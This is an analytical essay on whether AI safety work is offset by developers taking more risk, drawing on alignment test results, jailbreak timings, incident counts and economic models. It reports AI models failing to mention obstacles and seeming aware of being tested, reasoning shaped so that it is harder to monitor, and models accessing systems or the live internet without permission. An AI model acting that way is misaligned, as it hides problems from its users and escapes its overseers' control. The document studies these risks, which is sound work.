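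Tests of how models behave have a related weakness. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Measured misbehavior therefore stayed roughly level as capability rose. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, so its scores may be a less reliable guide to how it behaves outside tests. Even if the scores are accurate, a model that misbehaves equally often can do more harm if people trust it with longer and more important tasks. OpenAI may be treating each release's scores as the standard for the next, but total risk could still be rising.

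Anthropic has published one set of figures that hasn't stayed level. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of trouble. If the reasoning affects a model's score during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good whatever it is doing. Anthropic tries to prevent this, but found that the reasoning had affected the score in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz treats these as minimum figures, because Anthropic has repeatedly thought it had fixed the problem and then found more of it. Anthropic believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

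These figures come from accidents, so they are weak evidence of how much risk Anthropic was willing to accept, but they do show that part of its risk was outside its control. A company can't hold a risk steady by adjusting its releases if it only learns the cause after release.

### How long safeguards hold

The clearest improvement is in filters against biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but that finding one was taking much longer. It took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards varied widely between companies and between types of misuse, so the comparison shows what the better developers achieved in one area.

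A filter that takes forty times as much effort to get past doesn't necessarily cut the risk to one fortieth. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 malicious people would spend ten minutes trying to get past a filter, but only 50 would spend seven hours. The better filter cuts the number who succeed by 95%. For total risk to stay level, each of the remaining 50 would have to be 20 times as likely to cause a disaster with the newer model's help as with the older model's. That might be true if the older model was nearly useless to them, but not if it already gave them most of what they needed. Nobody has published real figures for how many people a better filter deters or how much more likely the newer model makes the rest to cause a disaster.

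The institute's later tests of Fable 5 covered hacking, so they can't extend the series. Taken alone, the biological figures fit partial compensation best, because only an unusually large increase in danger would cancel a change of this size. They also fit the view that risk doesn't constrain release. In that case, the developers would have released the same models anyway, and the public would have received the full benefit of the filters.

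Outside grades for safety have improved too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic went from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The institute changed its questions between editions, and it grades precautions rather than the danger that remains after them. Better grades can therefore confirm that safeguards improved, but a company's total risk could stay level or rise even if its grade improved every year.

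### Counting incidents

Drivers' behaviour affects accident statistics, and similar statistics exist for AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in a public database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Most were everyday harms such as faked images and faulty products. The count also depends on how much people use AI, which rose sharply, and on what journalists notice and companies disclose.

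Anthropic published its August Risk Report to be open about its risks, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards then added an entry for the report itself. A company that discloses more will therefore seem more dangerous in such a database than one that discloses less. Anthropic publishes the most about its failures, which may help explain why it has so many on record.

Even a company's count of its own incidents depends on how thoroughly it searches. In July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access. Staff collecting material for METR noticed that the search had missed a group of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged as possibly involving internet access, and found the same four cases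 and nothing else as serious. The office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, had meanwhile published a letter asking Anthropic what the first search covered and whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but the search deliberately included many tests unrelated to hacking, and only about 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access. The UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 acted without permission on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in earlier system cards.

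Deliberate misuse is even harder to count. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. That increase is the right thing to assess when estimating risk, but the report covers only a selection of the cases Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many were missed or whether the total is growing. The incident record so far is too short and too dependent on disclosure to support one of the five accounts over the others.

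### Risk per model and total risk

Most of these measures describe a single model, test or conversation, so they don't account for growth in use. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. If every user carried the same small chance of serious harm, that chance would have had to fall by 87.5% to keep the total risk constant. For catastrophic misuse, the number of dangerous people with access matters more than the total number of users, and may have grown more slowly. For misaligned models, the amount of unsupervised work they do probably matters most, and it has grown faster than almost anything else.

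Anthropic's ratings avoid this problem because they cover all its models together, but they leave out hacking, which Anthropic doesn't treat as one of its main catastrophic threats. Mowshowitz finds the omission strange. In 2026, concern about hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and OpenAI to hold back Astra. Hacking could have raised total risk sharply without changing any of the four ratings, except through the incidents that made Anthropic less sure about misalignment.

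OpenAI, Google and the other developers don't publish comparable ratings of their total risk, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's rising ratings are typical. A common method would help outsiders compare developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents could operate without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot covering a single month, so it can't show a trend unless METR repeats it with the same method.

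## If developers compensate, does safety research still lower risk?

Safety research still lowers risk if developers offset only part of each gain by taking more risk. But some people who worry about AI catastrophes think certain kinds of safety research make a catastrophe more likely. They mostly accept that the research solves real problems, and object to what companies do once those problems are solved.

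### Visible and hidden problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see from those they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a visible problem looks unsolved. For example, most AI companies wouldn't knowingly release a model that helped terrorists make biological weapons. But leaders may release a system without solving its hidden problems, which are obscure or commonly overlooked. In a follow-up list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai includes the dangers that AI systems that are bad at philosophy will lead people into catastrophic mistakes and that systems that coordinate very well will concentrate power.

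Dai argues that solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and there is less time to solve the hidden problems. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly visible problems has little value and may do harm, while making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. The argument persuaded at least one reader to care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

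Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer won't release a powerful system until somebody solves a visible problem, which will take three years, or two with extra research. The system also has a hidden problem, which would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if the system were released today. Each year that researchers work on the hidden problem before release lowers that risk by two percentage points. With the extra research, the developer releases the system a year earlier, so the hidden risk is 6% instead of 4%. The extra research doesn't reduce the harm from the visible problem, because the developer would have waited for the solution anyway.

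Now suppose the developer will release the system after two years whatever happens, and the visible problem adds five percentage points of risk if it is still unsolved. The same research then cuts the total risk from about 11% to 6%.

The argument therefore depends on whether leaders would wait, and several readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok's antisemitic posts. Dai replied that the argument still works for any problem that is likely to delay a release. That is true, but this narrower argument covers much less research. Another reader gave the example of Anthropic's written guidance on how its models should behave. If nobody worked on improving it, it would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

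Visible problems are also easier to work on, because researchers can reproduce them in test models and check whether a solution works. Solving them may also help researchers solve hidden ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback.

A more general reply was that "good things are good", so people should be suspicious of any argument that making something safer is bad because others will react badly. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could use the same argument, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. But capability research creates the danger directly, whereas a safeguard does harm only through someone else's decision.

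Dai's argument fits Fable 5 best, because Anthropic had finished the model and was holding it back until it had better filters. But that wait lasted only a few months. Solving the visible problem, misuse, did harm only if waiting somewhat longer would have reduced the hidden dangers by more than the filters reduced misuse.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safeguards can do harm even if they don't make anyone bolder. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

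The corresponding argument about AI has three main premises. The first is that a serious failure, which the paper defines as one that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. The third is that safeguards postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. It follows that people shouldn't provide safeguards unless they are willing to do something they expect to make the world worse.

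Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safeguards will improve faster than the danger grows, because safeguards always depend on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a single moment when it fell behind could be enough to cause a disaster.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If safeguards might prevent the disaster altogether, their effect on its probability matters as well as its size. A safeguard that halves the chance of a disaster but makes it 50% worse still reduces the expected harm by a quarter. *When is AI safety research harmful* adds that the danger of backfiring is smaller if failures get worse gradually instead of arriving all at once. People can then learn from the early ones, as OpenAI did when it tightened its research security after the Hugging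 Face incident.

### Cautious and reckless companies

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) blames uneven adoption ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
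4. Without strong regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

If all four are true, each new safeguard slows the cautious companies but not the reckless ones. A small lead then grows, because investors prefer the leader and its models help build their successors. Eventually a reckless company is far ahead. The post argues that with less safety research, the cautious companies would have stayed close enough to win. Strong regulation would have required everyone to adopt the safeguards.

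The post calls the second premise perhaps the weakest, and the evidence supports this. Its example of a cautious company is Anthropic, which lost business when the US government designated it a supply-chain risk. Yet by September 2026, Anthropic was ahead in the AI race, even though it wanted the race to slow down. Safeguards can also speed up releases, as they did with Fable 5, and business customers may prefer a supplier they trust.

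The fourth premise is only partly true. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced strong biological filters within a few months of each other. Companies may also shift between caution and recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce their players' behaviour with a few strategies that depended on what the rival did.

In Gan's model, the other labs slow down somewhat when one holds back, which is another reason for doubt. But the labs in the model are all equally careful, so it leaves out the possibility that a careless one takes the lead.

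Even if the premises are true, they are a better argument for regulation than against research. The post recommends spending more on policy, ideally without cutting research budgets.

### Perceived and actual risk

Oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are better than people at a task. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In an online exchange, a critic argued that this work could reduce perceived risk much more than actual risk.

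The critic argued that researchers fix only the dangers they understand. People may overestimate some dangers too, but being too careful about one danger doesn't protect them from another they underestimate. Governments might also see several companies' safety teams working on the same method and conclude that experts think it is good enough. The critic worried mainly about decision-makers who are careful but somewhat overconfident, since the most reckless ones would ignore the research anyway.

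A researcher who defended the work replied that the same argument would apply to most other fields, where people improved safety without thinking much about compensation and risk still fell. He added that if lower perceived risk speeds up AI development, higher perceived risk should slow it down, but he thought that stopping all work on building safe AI would hardly affect the pace. The critic agreed that this was true of the most reckless companies.

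By the end, the critic and the defender disagreed mainly about whether technical work can make much difference without international coordination. The critic thought a catastrophe was very likely without coordination, and so the most valuable research was whatever would persuade people to coordinate. The defender thought better methods could reduce the risk even if nobody coordinated, and put the chance of a complete ban on frontier research below 5%.

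The critic's mechanism can turn partial compensation into a net loss. Suppose that a method lowers actual risk by 0.2 percentage points, but the company's leaders believe it lowers risk by 0.5 points. If they spend half of the gain they think they have, they add 0.25 points of risk, and the offset share is 1.25. In general, if the leaders correctly judge the risk they add,

*offset share = share of the perceived gain spent × (perceived fall ÷ actual fall)*

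If companies respond to safety research by taking on extra risk equal to 30% of the reduction they think it achieved, the research increases overall risk only when they overestimate that reduction by more than a factor of about 3.3. Errors that large are possible. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its sabotage risk very low without knowing that one of its models had already broken into another organisation's systems.

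### The case for safety research

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that much safety research evaluates risks, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities. This research doesn't make AI systems safer directly, but alarming results give companies a reason to hold back, as OpenAI did with some internal work on Astra. Reassuring results can have the opposite effect. Still, better evidence at least makes a company more likely to be cautious at the right time.

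Compensation also usually seems to be partial, on the roads and in Gan's model, and it takes time. If a safeguard halves a yearly risk of 1% and the developer needs 18 months to build a model that brings the risk back to 1%, the safeguard still lowers the total risk over those 18 months by about 0.75 percentage points. If a company would release the same model with or without the safeguard, the public keeps the whole benefit for as long as the safeguard works.

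Faster safety progress might even encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Both face a growing risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above a steadily rising safety threshold. They can race, or they can keep pace with the threshold and pause whenever they get ahead of it. When safety improves faster, they give up less progress by keeping pace, so they can sustain this restraint under a wider range of conditions.

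In this model, firms that keep pace with the threshold use every safety improvement to develop more capable AI, yet their risk stays at zero. Compensation is harmless if developers return to a low enough level of risk. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

### What each side would have to show

Critics who say a piece of research backfires need to show that its offset share is above 1, not just that developers respond to it. Its defenders need to show that the share is below 1 over the whole period the research affects, including any delay before developers compensate.

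| Claim | Offset share it requires | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving visible problems backfires | Above 1, counting hidden dangers | A solution brings a release forward, and the lost time adds more risk than the solution removes |
| Research without regulation backfires | Above 1 for the whole industry | Reckless companies take the lead because cautious ones adopt new safeguards |
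| Oversight research backfires | Above 1 | Companies' risk estimates fall several times as far as independent estimates |
| Safety research lowers risk | Below 1 | Total risk stays below what it would have been without the research |
| Researchers can ignore compensation when choosing projects | Near 0, or similar for every project | Companies respond in much the same way to very different safeguards |

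The last claim is hard to defend, because offset shares on the roads ranged from about zero to more than 1. Suppose one project would reduce risk by 1 percentage point if nobody compensated, and another by 0.4 points. If their offset shares are 0.8 and 0.3, the first reduces risk by 0.2 points and the second by 0.28. Both are worth doing, but the second is better, even though its effect before compensation is smaller.

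### Choosing work that is hard to offset

One of the ways Trammell suggests to find such projects, other things being equal, is to look for a long delay before the developer can compensate. The benefit of a better filter lasts longer at a company whose next model is a year away than at one with a finished but unreleased model, as Anthropic had in the spring of 2026.

He also recommends making moderately capable systems safer without making the most capable ones much safer. For example, a filter that recognises questions about known pathogens protects the public from a model that can only repeat published knowledge. It offers little protection against a model that could design a new pathogen, so it gives the company little reason to release such a model. The drawback is that the most capable systems may pose the worst dangers.

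Compensation also depends on how content decision-makers would be without the technology. If a safeguard helps most at high levels of capability, Trammell expects more compensation from those who would be content without it, because they were holding back more to begin with. He suggests that life without AI may be better in the United States than in China, since Americans are richer. If so, this kind of safeguard would lead to more compensation on American systems than on Chinese ones. The reverse would hold for safeguards that help most at low capability. This criterion is hard to apply because nobody has measured how content the relevant people would be.

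Finally, Trammell prefers safeguards that work better than the developer believes. Screening by companies that make DNA to order could be an example, because it can stop somebody from acting on a model's advice, and a developer may not count on it when deciding what to release. Deliberately hiding a safeguard's strength would be harder to justify, and usually impractical, because a developer must know about a safeguard to use it.

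Researchers should also check whether a project is really about safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some safety scores closely follow general capability, so they will probably improve as models get better, and that improvement doesn't show that overall risk has fallen. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends reporting a project's effects on both safety and capability.

### Limits from outside

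A company can't compensate in a way that the law prevents. Heavy lorries in the European Union must have a device that limits their speed to about 90 kilometres an hour, so a driver with better brakes can't respond by exceeding that speed, although he can still follow other vehicles more closely. Trammell suggests policies that improve safeguards and cap capability together. In his model, a developer already at its cap can't offset better safeguards by raising capability, so the whole safety gain remains.

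Regulators can also allow some compensation but limit it. Suppose an American nuclear plant halves its yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Under the rule that lets a change raise that chance by up to 1 in 100,000, a single change could undo at most a fifth of the improvement.

American limits on AI are looser. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models. In August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its voluntary framework for vetting models before release. In a June essay, Amodei worried that early policy actions were at least a year behind the technology.

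In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed as before. Even if the audits made every lab do five times as much safety research, the risk would still be 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research would reduce it to 4%. Such a limit would be drastic, leaving only 0.06% of computing power for capability research at the original level of safety research. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common limit would reduce it to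 3.8%.

Liability, by contrast, makes a disaster more expensive for the developer but lets it choose how capable to make its systems. The driving-simulator experiment suggests this could help, since people had fewer accidents when each one cost them more. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost. Nuclear power has a similar problem, and since 1957 American law has capped what the industry must pay for an accident.

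Liability may also reduce risk while making developers compensate more for safety improvements. In Trammell's model, the developer with fixed budget shares has a survival probability of 0.37 both before and after safety work doubles from 10 to 20. If liability makes a catastrophe worse for that developer by five units of value, the probability is 0.61 before the doubling and 0.47 after it. Survival is more likely with liability in both cases, but the developer now responds to the added safety work by taking on enough extra risk to outweigh the gain, because it had been holding back so much.

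Requirements that tighten with capability could prevent this. Suppose that each new model makes a successful misuse twice as harmful. A rule requiring developers to halve the share of attacks that get past the filters would only keep risk constant. A rule requiring them to cut it by two-thirds would lower risk by a third with each model. Developers could still use better safeguards to release stronger models, but only if risk also fell. The British duty to keep reducing nuclear risk has a similar purpose, though it doesn't set a rate.

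Any such limit has to cover rivals and let them check on each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor each other well, each may keep going, hoping the other gives up first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A limit that applied only to released models would still let firms build that lead in secret.
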